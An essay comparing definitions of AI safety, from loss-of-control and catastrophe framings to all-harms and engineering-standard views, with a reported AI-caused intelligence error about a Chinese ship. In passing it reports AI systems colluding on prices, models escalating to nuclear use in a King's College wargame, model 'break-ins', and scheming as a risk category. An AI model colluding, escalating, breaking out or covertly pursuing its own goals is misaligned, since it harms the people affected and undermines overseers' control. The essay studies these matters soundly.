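The definition the Future of Life Institute uses for its PhD fellowships covers only research aimed at existential risk, but its advocacy covers other risks too. The institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) divides the extreme risks it opposes into societal, physical and existential risks. The societal risks include political chaos and "epistemic collapse", in which a society loses its ability to establish what is true. The physical risks include biological, nuclear and cyber catastrophes. The document's example of an existential risk is losing control of superhuman AI or losing control to it.

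The institute also opposes extreme concentrations of power, such as a government that uses AI to watch and control its whole population, or a few companies that become more powerful than elected governments. Neither requires a misaligned system, and a surveillance system that obeys a dictator perfectly gives the dictator more control.

The Future of Life Institute's spending and campaigning suggest that it takes its broader list of risks seriously. It campaigns against deepfakes and lethal autonomous weapons, has made films about AI in nuclear command, and has a programme of up to $5 million for projects on power concentration. It would still have this work to do if every country signed and kept to a treaty against superintelligence, whereas MIRI would have achieved most of what it now works for.

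The institute defines safety as preventing any AI catastrophe, but it does not give everything on the list equal weight. Its most drastic demand, a moratorium of at least 15 years on developing superintelligence, mainly addresses loss of control.

### Harms that nobody intends

Zwetsloot and Dafoe begin their argument for adding structural risk alongside accidents and misuse with how people explain a disaster. Someone who suspects an accident looks for the system that failed, and someone who suspects misuse looks for the person who abused the system. Both look at the last step before the harm, and the remedies they find, such as better engineering, restrictions on access or punishment for the culprit, also apply to that step.

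But pressure from competitors, customers and enemies helps determine how much danger engineers and users accept, as it did when Uber's engineers switched off a car's emergency brake. AI can also change this pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether a new technology creates trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance, and whether it makes a competition look winner-take-all. If it does, the danger can grow even when every system works as designed and every user behaves reasonably, so repairing systems and punishing criminals would not remove it.

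Social scientists similarly distinguish between structure, the circumstances in which people act, and agency, what individuals choose to do. Real disasters usually involve both. Boeing made unsafe design choices in its 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Most people would call the crashes accidents and also blame Boeing. Adding competition as a structural cause does not excuse the company.

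It therefore makes more sense to look for structural causes of any harm than to treat structural harms as a separate category. The Center for AI Safety's table is slightly misleading because it puts structural causes in the row for AI races and accidents in the row for organisations, when many accidents would belong in both. The division is useful mainly as a reminder to look for remedies in more than one place.

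#### An example: faster targeting

Suppose two rival states each depend on mobile missile launchers to deter an attack. Finding the other side's launchers takes days because analysts have to search satellite images by hand. If one state receives a worrying report, its leaders can spend a day checking whether it is true.

The first state then buys an AI system that finds the launchers within an hour. It wants the system only for defence, and the software works perfectly. But the second state's leaders cannot be sure of that intention, so they have to assume that they could lose their launchers within an hour of a decision to attack. They give field commanders permission to fire without consulting the capital. The first state's analysts read this change as preparation for war and recommend a faster response of their own.

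So far nobody has misused anything and no system has failed. But when the next false alarm comes, perhaps from a faulty radar with no AI in it, both governments will have minutes to check it instead of a day. Making the targeting software more accurate would not help and might make matters worse by making the second state's launchers even easier to destroy. A hotline between the capitals or an agreement to keep the launchers out of reach would do more to reduce the danger.

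Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. If the second state had AI that could interpret a satellite image in a minute, its leaders could spend the rest of the hour thinking. Whether AI leaves leaders with less time overall depends on whether it speeds up attacks more than it speeds up the work of understanding them.

There is good evidence that targeting has become faster. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reported that AI-aided software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in that time, or about one every minute and a half, but we can't infer from that rate how long anyone spent checking each target, because many people can check targets at once. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that humans make the lethal decisions, but CNN reported that the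 law places no explicit limits on where a military may use AI in choosing and attacking targets. Legal experts told CNN that the speed raises questions about when and how often a person must be involved.

*The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsch, 2025) argues that the need to respond very quickly to drone swarms and cyber attacks is pushing armed forces towards autonomy, despite official policies of human control. The campaign against Iran is consistent with this. It does not test the last part of the example, in which a nuclear-armed rival responds by shortening its own deliberations, so that part still rests on reasoning about deterrence.

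### Many systems and slow losses

Critch and Krueger's June 2020 report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, applies similar reasoning to human extinction. It examines 29 technical research directions that might reduce the risk. They focus only on extinction because it is a fairly concrete outcome that almost everyone wants to avoid, while thinking about other global catastrophes would involve a great deal of speculation. Their threshold for severity is therefore as strict as that of people who hold the loss-of-control definition, but they consider more causes.

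The researchers divide their subject by how many people or groups delegate tasks and how many AI systems carry them out. The simplest case is one user and one system, where the problem is to make the system do what the user wants. The hardest is many users with many systems. Even if alignment were solved for one user, two defence systems could each obey their own government perfectly and together start a war that neither government wanted.

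Critch and Krueger also list "hazardous social conditions" that make a disaster more likely, including unsafe races to develop AI, people losing their economic role, and people becoming too dependent on machines to manage without them. ARCHES treats some of these as problems computer scientists can work on, for example by designing ways for several parties to share control of one system. It also presents today's problems of fairness and accountability as possible matters of survival if AI becomes powerful enough that governing it badly could endanger everyone.

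In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, describes three ways groups of AI agents can go wrong. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, like two drivers who both swerve to the same side. Agents with different goals may end up in a conflict that harms them all. Agents may also cooperate when people would rather they competed, as when pricing systems in rival shops settle on high prices without being told to. The report widens the scope of safety to include failures that a developer could miss even after testing each agent thoroughly on its own.

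*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger also co-wrote, describes how AI could cause a catastrophe without any sudden disaster. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, the institutions have less reason to look after them. Voting and consumer choice could continue but lose their influence. Each change might be small and welcome to whoever made it, yet people could end up permanently powerless.

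Oil-rich countries are a partial comparison. A ruler who can live on oil revenue needs less from taxpayers and often gives them less say. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it kept them. This suggests that disempowerment would depend a good deal on what protections people had built by the time AI could replace them, which makes it seem less inevitable than the argument alone might imply.

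Gradual disempowerment falls under both the definition of safety as preventing catastrophe and the broader definitions of loss of control, including the passive loss described in the previous section.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

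Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about a Chinese ship, using intelligence related to its manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified communications intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary, checked work.

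The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials called off the operation only after looking more closely at the underlying intelligence and finding the error. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

The account comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. Schuler reports that neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had no immediate comment. The report is detailed and quite believable, but nobody outside CNN seems to have confirmed it.

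It is harder to judge how close the two countries came to war. One source said that the intelligence report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". Boarding a nuclear power's ship is serious, especially in wartime, but it does not automatically lead to fighting. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection found none, and China was angry, but no fighting followed. That case also shows that governments made this kind of mistake long before chatbots existed.

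In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) uses the incident to criticise the attention given to rogue AI. Politicians and the press had spent September worrying that AI might escape control, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and AI companies disclosed break-ins by their models. Biddle thinks few politicians or journalists asked the same questions about the Defense Department. He complains that accounts of how a language model could end humanity remain vague, whereas this error occurred while a human was directly supervising the system and could have led two nuclear powers into war.

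His point about supervision is good. A chatbot that misreads a manifest has not deceived anyone or tried to gain power, so tests for those behaviours would not have caught the problem. An off switch would not have helped either, because nobody knew there was a reason to use it. The necessary safeguard was a rule requiring someone to trace the claim to its evidence before the report went out. CNN found that parts of the military and intelligence services followed different procedures and had no single standard for checking AI output.

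Biddle is less convincing when he suggests that the incident could have led to human extinction. His path from boarding a ship to killing everyone leaves out as many steps as the scenarios he criticises. He also offers little evidence that worry about rogue AI caused people to neglect military errors, since the public learned of this one only in September. Two prominent critics of the AI industry, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, made a similar argument in The Guardian. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarises their complaint as being that policymakers overlook unreliable AI in high-stakes settings because they are focusing on hypothetical superintelligence. (The headline gets the date wrong, since the near miss was in the spring.)

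The incident is relevant to the catastrophe definition but falls outside the usual loss-of-control definition. It would also fit more than one row of the Center for AI Safety's table, because the chatbot made a mistake, the organisation failed to check it, and the Pentagon had been trying since January to become an "AI-first" force. The sequence illustrates why the 2021 agenda warned about relying too much on AI in command centres.

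### Whether AI researchers should work on war

Preventing wars has traditionally been the job of diplomats, military officers and arms control experts. If AI safety includes it, the field might absorb a large part of foreign policy. People who are good at training neural networks have no special skill in deterrence or negotiation, and could confidently give bad advice. They might also have less time for problems that few other people can solve.

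One reply is that a field can include work that most of its members cannot do. Public health includes both vaccine research and sewers, though immunologists are not expected to build sewers. The Center for AI Safety's proposals for treaties and legal liability require diplomats and lawyers. Including war in AI safety means only that someone in the field should work on it, preferably someone with expertise in war.

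Some questions about war also need AI researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues conceded in 2021 that technology alone would not be enough, but urged technical researchers to apply their skills to the dangers around AI. One such skill is calibration, which means making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A calibrated chatbot could have shown the analyst how uncertain its guess about the Chinese ship was. That would not have helped if the uncertainty had been lost when the analyst had AI rewrite the finding as a standard report, so someone would also have to study how people use the answers.

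Researchers have begun to test how AI models behave in military crises. An article carried by Transcend (2026) describes an experiment at King's College London that put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of imaginary nuclear powers during a crisis modelled on the Cold War. Nobody instructed the models to escalate or to win at any cost. Under deadline pressure, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 also reached it twice, but both times the simulation's rule for accidents had made its chosen action more severe.

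A model playing a game may not behave as it would when advising a real government, and a government could ignore the advice. Still, an arms control expert would struggle to run such an experiment without help from people who understand language models, and those people need the expert to tell them which crises are realistic.

The reply is weakest where AI contributes to a war indirectly. An AI researcher can help measure how well software finds mobile launchers, but has no particular advantage in persuading two governments to limit it. Google DeepMind's technical plan for safety sets structural risks aside, and a company's researchers could reasonably do so while agreeing that the risks are serious. But if every organisation with technical expertise did the same, diplomats would have to negotiate limits on systems whose speed and error rates they could not independently check.

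## Safety as reducing every harm from AI

The all-harms definition covers harms of any size and from any cause, as long as they come from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini state it most carefully. They say a research project belongs to AI safety "just in case it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems, where "just in case" is philosophers' usage for "if and only if". Research on preventing a chatbot from helping someone start a pandemic counts, and so does research on preventing a hiring program from marking down women. Because the definition includes development, it also covers harm that happens before anyone uses a system, such as environmental damage from training a model or the mistreatment of workers who prepare its data.

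Even a definition this wide leaves out many moral questions about AI. Suppose a welfare office uses software to decide who receives a benefit. A researcher who tries to stop the software from wrongly refusing people is doing safety research. A researcher who asks whether the office had the right to hand such decisions to a private company is asking about legitimacy, and the answer could be no even if the software never made a mistake. A campaigner who wants compensation for people already refused is seeking justice for a past harm, which does not in itself prevent future harm.

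Transparency research counts as safety research if engineers study how the software reaches its decisions in order to correct them, but not if they do it only because applicants deserve reasons. Work on benefits, such as using AI to give citizens new forms of political representation, is also outside the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow one project to belong to several fields, so a safety researcher can also care about justice.

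### The argument from a common purpose

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They do not claim that everyone already uses the phrase their way. They judge a concept by whether it explains why the field's central projects belong together and whether using it would help reduce the harm AI causes.

The projects that everyone accepts as AI safety appear to have little in common. Some philosophers ask whether almost any intelligent agent would have a reason to seek power, while some engineers write software that detects when a model receives an unusual input. They use different methods and may never read each other's work, but both are trying to prevent harm from AI.

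The two philosophers argue that a definition restricted to future catastrophes does worse on this test. They think it fits poorly with experiments on present models and separates harms that share a cause, such as hate speech and bomb-making instructions. Some predicted catastrophes are also larger versions of harms that social researchers already study. If AI permanently deprived people of political power by corrupting elections, for example, research on today's election misinformation would be directly relevant. They reject a definition based on engineering methods for a similar reason, because it would exclude work by philosophers. A definition wider than their own would include projects with no shared purpose.

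This explains well what the central projects share, but it doesn't quite establish where the field should end. Smoking causes both heart disease and lung cancer, yet cardiologists and oncologists train separately because treating the two diseases requires different knowledge. Hate speech and bomb-making instructions could likewise have one cause and still need different specialists, since a company can judge hate speech by reading it but needs a chemist to tell whether the instructions would work.

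### Three imagined research communities

For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three ways of organising AI safety. In the "Safe Scenario", the community ranks projects by how much harm it expects them to prevent, and governments consult anyone who knows how to prevent harm. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", only catastrophic harm from future systems counts, both for ranking projects and for choosing experts. In the "Engineering Scenario", the community and governments consider all harms but favour only projects and experts that use engineering methods.

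The last two communities exclude some projects before anyone has assessed how much good they would do. The two philosophers conclude that the Safe Scenario would probably prevent the most harm. They add that a narrow definition makes "safety-washing" easier, since a company could talk earnestly about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

One worry is that a broader field would give less money and attention to work on catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced harm more than other work does. They suspect that it doesn't, in which case a field devoted to catastrophes would be more dangerous than a broader one.

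The comparison almost guarantees its own result, because a community that always ranks projects by the harm they prevent will naturally do better than one that ignores some of them. But a definition only determines which projects are eligible, not how well people rank them. A community that adopted the all-harms definition might still follow fashion or fund whatever its senior members happened to study.

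Ranking projects by merit would be hard even for well-intentioned people. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. The first would correct a hospital's triage software and save about ten lives. The second would slightly reduce the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that would kill ten million people. Lowering that chance by one in 100,000 would save 100 lives on average, making the pandemic project the better choice, but lowering it by one in ten million would save only one. No experiment can tell such small probabilities apart, so two funders who agree completely about the definition of AI safety may still make opposite choices.

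The funder might also choose the hospital just because it can check the result. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that technical work is much easier to do and assess on existing systems. They give this as a reason not to require a link to future systems, but it also suggests how a broad field could neglect catastrophic risks without anyone deciding that they mattered less. Reserving some money for speculative work might therefore reduce more harm than holding a single open competition.

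### What separate fields miss

The three scenarios also leave out everyone who works on AI's harms without calling it AI safety. Researchers on bias and accountability have had two large conferences of their own since 2018, and a project excluded from "AI safety" may fit well there. The exclusion does the most damage if the safety label brings money and access to ministers that the bias and accountability label does not, or if researchers in each field miss useful work in the other.

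There is good evidence that the two sides mostly ignore each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from those two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. It used a language model to score each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The model scored 95.4% of the papers low on both measures and only 59 papers high on both.

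The scores are rough. When the researchers first checked a sample by hand, their agreement with the model was moderate on engagement and only fair on integration. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements. Still, the result is so lopsided that moderate errors would not reverse it.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found a similar divide in who writes papers together. Of the collaborations in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, 83.1% stayed within safety or within ethics. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. However, the study sorted people by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used both safety and ethics keywords. It also left out preprints, where a lot of safety research first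 appears. Individual researchers probably cross the boundary more often than the 83.1% figure suggests.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study models whose reasoning nobody can follow, benchmarks that measure the wrong thing, and systems that get worse when conditions change. For example, an ethics researcher may ask whether a lending model becomes unfair when different people start applying for loans, while a safety researcher may ask whether a robot still works in an unfamiliar building. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in the two fields can reinvent each other's ideas if they stay apart.

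The fields overlap most on whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of the 59 papers that combined the fields dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the papers that kept them separate. None of the 59 dealt with making systems robust against attack. This suggests cooperation is much more useful on some subjects than others.

In one example of useful cooperation, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used a safety technique to address a question from ethics. Anthropic normally trained its models using a list of principles written by its own researchers. For this experiment, about 1,000 people, chosen to represent the American population, proposed principles and voted on them. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that a model trained on the public's list performed as well as one trained on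 the company's and showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

That is a reason for joint projects, and perhaps for joint conferences, but a weaker reason to merge the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend working together on shared problems but doubt that uniting the communities is always feasible or desirable, because separate groups can pursue independent ideas without diluting them. Nobody has measured whether a merged field would prevent more harm, which is what the second test requires.

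Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that conferences and journals publish research on social and catastrophic harms together, that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders consider grant applications that never mention catastrophe. The first proposal has little downside and would expose researchers to useful ideas. Merging company teams is riskier, because daily complaints about current products could easily push aside work on dangers that have not appeared yet. The third proposal makes sense for funders that want to reduce harm in general, but a funder with a narrower purpose can reasonably keep to that purpose.

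### Too many harms for one field

Other critics think the broad definition covers too much for one field. After the Bletchley summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this with asking the American agency that protects workers from physical injury to also prevent discrimination and retrain people who lose their jobs. Fearnley and Habli (2025) report both objections in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* and see a risk that "safety" becomes too vague to guide anyone.

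They also think a wider meaning encourages developers to look for harms they might have missed and to state plainly which ones they have dealt with. A company that calls its chatbot safe would have to explain whether it means only that the chatbot won't help build a weapon, or also that it won't make a lonely user more dependent on it.

The objection applies more to some broad definitions than to others. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude justice and legitimacy, so their definition does not cover every value. But it does cover economic harm, and it is unclear how a safety researcher would decide whether a program that replaces 500 clerks and lowers prices for a million customers is harmful overall. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise that extends safety to psychological harm but leaves out systemic harm, such as social inequality that AI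 can reinforce, because present safety methods cannot handle it.

A vague definition of safety can also help a company look responsible. Researchers cited by Fearnley and Habli use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. This is easier when safety includes many desirable qualities. Companies can therefore abuse either the narrow or the broad definition, and a company's specific commitments matter more than which definition it adopts.

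### Safety on whose terms?

The political case for a broader definition concerns who decides which harms matter. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, made this case in their Science article *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda attracting this support could not answer the most important questions.

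Lazar and Nelson called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, if a technical test showed that a model follows instructions reliably, researchers taking this approach would also ask who gives the instructions and what they stand to gain. Lazar and Nelson argued that, without checks, people use advanced digital technology to gain money and influence even when this damages democracy, social justice and rights. In their view, making AI safe includes protecting those values.

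A result from technical safety research supports part of their case. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell considered a person who cares about several independent things but gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of them. The system improves the included things by making the others worse. Under fairly mild assumptions, if the system keeps going, there is no limit to how much worse off the person eventually becomes, even though the system's score keeps rising.

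At a workshop at Stanford in November 2023, which Lazar helped to organise, Hadfield-Menell suggested reading the same mathematics as a description of a society in which each thing that matters belongs to a different group of people. For example, a video service might optimise for viewers' attention and advertisers' sales but ignore what parents want. It would then gradually make things worse for parents, rather than just failing to benefit them, because it could keep increasing attention and sales by sacrificing what parents want. Valenzuela and Harding report that some of the audience doubted how well this applies to real systems, since the conclusion may not follow if the groups' interests are connected. Parents who are also viewers, for instance, could leave. It is still a neat argument that leaving people out can be a technical failure as well as an unfair one.

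Wang (2024) argues in *Contesting AI Safety* that the language of existential risk serves particular commercial and political interests. When the potential victim is all of humanity, people can easily stop asking whom AI is already harming. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, raised this in a speech during the Bletchley summit. She asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes faces something "existential for her".

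Wang's main example of a political interest is the rivalry between the United States and China. American limits on chip exports are mostly about competition, but they also restrict who can build the most capable AI, so officials can describe them as safety measures. Fear that China will win a race to build dangerous AI makes the limits look even more necessary. But the resulting hostility could raise the risk of catastrophe, and Wang thinks talk of existential safety hides this trade-off.

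This is a good example of how a government can use a fear of extinction for another purpose. It does not show that the fear is mistaken, or that the people who hold it share the government's aims. MIRI and ControlAI want to prohibit superintelligence, which would be against the interests of companies trying to build it. The critique is therefore more convincing about how officials and executives use the idea than about why researchers believe it.

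The political critics also question who has the legitimate authority to decide what counts as harm. *What is AI alignment?*, an article in The Conversation, argues that public debate and democratic institutions should determine the rules for AI, and that technologists should not decide which risks and values count. A company that adopted the all-harms definition and reduced every harm on its list would still not meet this objection if it had written the list by itself.

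### Organisations that work on present harms

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued explicitly for the broad definition. In *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, published before the Bletchley summit, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) asked the British government to include in AI safety accidents, misuse, structural harms such as the concentration of economic power, and supply chain harms such as poor working conditions and the misuse of personal data in building AI. They pointed out that people already use "safety" broadly for food, medicines and air travel.

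They also feared that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would exempt every existing system from international rules. They thought the government did not have to choose between extreme risks and other harms, because testing systems before release and holding developers accountable would help with many risks at once. This argument is persuasive for general measures, but a test for racial bias will not show whether a model can design a virus, and both tests need funding.

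None of the four objectives in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) contains the word "safety", though the word appears elsewhere in the document. The institute wants to find out what "AI in the public interest" could mean, shape how public services use AI, improve the incentives for managing AI's risks, and examine ways of redistributing power. The third objective easily fits the definition of safety as reducing every harm from AI. The fourth fits only insofar as redistributing power prevents harm, and the institute also seems to want redistribution for its own sake.

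The AI Now Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 2017, likewise describes its aims in terms other than safety. It opposes commercial surveillance, the consolidation of power in very few companies, and a lack of public accountability. It sometimes uses "safety" for a particular subject, as in its 2024 publication on assuring the safety and security of military AI. Most of its work would reduce harm if it succeeded, but it would still object to the consolidation of power even if the companies' products worked perfectly.

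Neither organisation explains its choice of words in the description of its aims. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) suggests one possible reason. Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, another American research group, was responding to Harris's speech. Harris had defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity, and many people applauded. Chen noted that Harris had still based policy on "safe AI". Even a very broad idea of safety may be the wrong starting point for groups that also want to ask who should own a system, or whether anyone should build it.

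The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports engineering research, has extended its use of "safety" well beyond its traditional concern with life and property at sea, on land and in the air. *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the foundation, draws on a review of 333 sources and argues that nobody can use an AI system safely unless its makers also created it safely. Its account of safety covers the people who label data under exploitative conditions and communities whose water is polluted by mining for minerals.

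## Safety as engineers already define it

Engineers who build brakes, reactors and aircraft had a working definition of safety long before AI safety became a concern. Under this definition, a system is safe if, in its intended setting, it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. Unlike the all-harms definition, which is used to classify research projects, the engineering definition applies to systems, and a manufacturer can use it to decide whether a product is ready to sell.

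*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that is better known as Guide 51, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The tolerable level of risk is whatever people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society", so a product can be safe even if it occasionally hurts someone.

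Guide 51 discourages using the word "safe" as a description, because buyers may take it as a promise that nothing can go wrong. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Following that advice, a company should say that its chatbot refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, rather than call it safe.

Other standards apply the same idea to particular technologies. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems that perform safety functions, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Fearnley and Habli note that compliance often serves as evidence that a manufacturer has met its legal duties. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third edition of IEC 61508. The draft, as described by BSI, Britain's standards body, explicitly applies to some classes of AI software.

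### Why a model cannot be safe by itself

Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants an AI model to read handwritten prescriptions and print the labels. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The model misreads one prescription in 10,000, and the pharmacy handles 500,000 a year, so it prints about 50 wrong labels a year. A pharmacist checks every label and misses one wrong label in 100, so one reaches a patient every two years. One in 50 of the wrong labels that reach patients causes a serious injury, so the pharmacy can expect one serious injury every 100 years.

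The hospital, its patients and its regulator have agreed to tolerate one injury every 1,000 years, so the system is not yet safe. The pharmacy adds software that checks each label against the patient's medical record and catches 19 of every 20 errors the pharmacist misses. The expected rate falls to one injury every 2,000 years, so the system is now safe by the agreed standard.

If the hospital removed both checks, it could expect one serious injury a year. A shop that used the same model to read handwritten sock orders would injure nobody. The model's error rate is the same in every case, so "the model is safe" has no meaning until someone specifies the use, the safeguards and the risk people will tolerate.

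IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how reliable they need to be. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) lists the standard's four levels in a table. A function at the lowest level may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level between 0.001% and 0.01%. The pharmacy's record check, which fails 5% of the time, would fall in the lowest level.

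This approach is hard to apply to general-purpose AI because its developers often avoid stating a purpose. Habli adds in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024) that a customer with a specific use in mind often cannot examine the model or its training data well enough to estimate the likelihood of harm. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

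Researchers can state a precise safety claim about one use of a general-purpose model. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robot manufacturer that wants Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for its products. They set a target probability below 1 in 10,000 that three months' use would cause unacceptable harm, defined as a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty over the lifetime of the products. They divided that 1 in 10,000 among possible causes of harm and allotted 1 in 40,000 to scheming, in which the AI system covertly pursues a goal of its own. They acknowledge that they did not derive the 1 in 10,000 figure from anything.

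### Habli's wider version

Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He keeps the stated context and the idea of acceptable risk, but includes more kinds of harm than Guide 51. Engineers traditionally put physical injury first, followed by damage to property, and more recently added harm to the environment and to psychological wellbeing. Habli also wants AI safety to address discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions.

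He also includes indirect causes, such as a program that gives bad advice to a doctor who makes the final decision. He insists on asking who finds a risk unacceptable, and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to help answer.

This brings Habli close to the all-harms definition, but the two definitions can still lead to different conclusions. If patients accept a small risk from a diagnostic program because it finds more cancers, Habli could call its use safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would still count research to reduce that risk further as safety research.

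Habli says AI safety must be "both expansive and specific", covering many harms but also including the specialist methods that control physical and psychological ones. Those methods are hard to apply to the other harms on his list. An engineer can count the people a lending program wrongly refuses, but it is much less clear how to score the severity of damage to trust in elections, or who could agree on a tolerable amount.

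### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli think the meaning of safety has broadened through what the psychologist Nick Haslam calls concept creep, the gradual expansion of ideas about harm. One of Haslam's examples is bullying. In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. It later came to include milder behaviour, such as a single unintended act (vertical creep), and new settings, such as offices and the internet (horizontal creep).

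They argue that the meaning of safety has expanded horizontally to include existential risk and systemic injustice, such as hiring programs that reinforce racial discrimination and propaganda that weakens democracy. It has also expanded vertically, from severe psychological damage such as trauma to milder effects such as anxiety or dependence on a chatbot. This is partly out of concern for vulnerable users, who may suffer badly from something that hardly affects most people.

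Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this to the technology. Older safety-critical systems, such as those in nuclear power stations, mostly followed fixed rules within clear boundaries, so they could do only certain kinds of damage. A chatbot can hold an open-ended conversation with anyone and adapt to that person's weaknesses.

They see two main benefits in the wider meaning. Assessing many harms together can reveal how the harms interact and where reducing one would make another worse. The wider meaning could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A developer would have to explain in the safety case for whom the remaining risk was acceptable.

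Expanding the concept of safety has drawbacks, including the vagueness and safetywashing described in the previous section and quarrels within the field. Some researchers who work on reliable systems do not want to be associated with longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, or with other movements linked to existential risk. Blurred boundaries can also make it harder to decide who is responsible for a problem such as unfair lending. Fearnley and Habli take no side on whether the expansion is good overall, but warn that people who keep strictly to the old concept could miss serious harms.

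Their account fits the history of "safety" better than the history of "AI safety", which people already associated with superintelligence in early 2015. Extinction is also partly a familiar kind of harm to engineers, since it would kill people. But existential risk includes other harms that go beyond Guide 51. Fearnley and Habli point out that it also covers the loss of human autonomy and of the ability to create a worthwhile future.

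### Safety terms in defence

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies and organisations focused on "AI safety" of "safety revisionism", by which they mean borrowing engineers' terms while discarding the requirements behind them.

Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is the safety case. Normally, people first agree how much risk to accept, then use a safety case to show that a system meets that threshold. They say Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses a safety case to help set the threshold. They also criticise companies for promising that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining one or giving a probability, which makes it impossible for outsiders to check whether a company has kept its promise.

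Who sets the threshold matters as much as the number. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and nuclear power, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, because people already accepted similar risks in everyday life. He thought experts in a democracy should calculate risks and let society decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now both calculate the risks and decide which to accept, and that they justify looser limits by citing the need to stay ahead of China.

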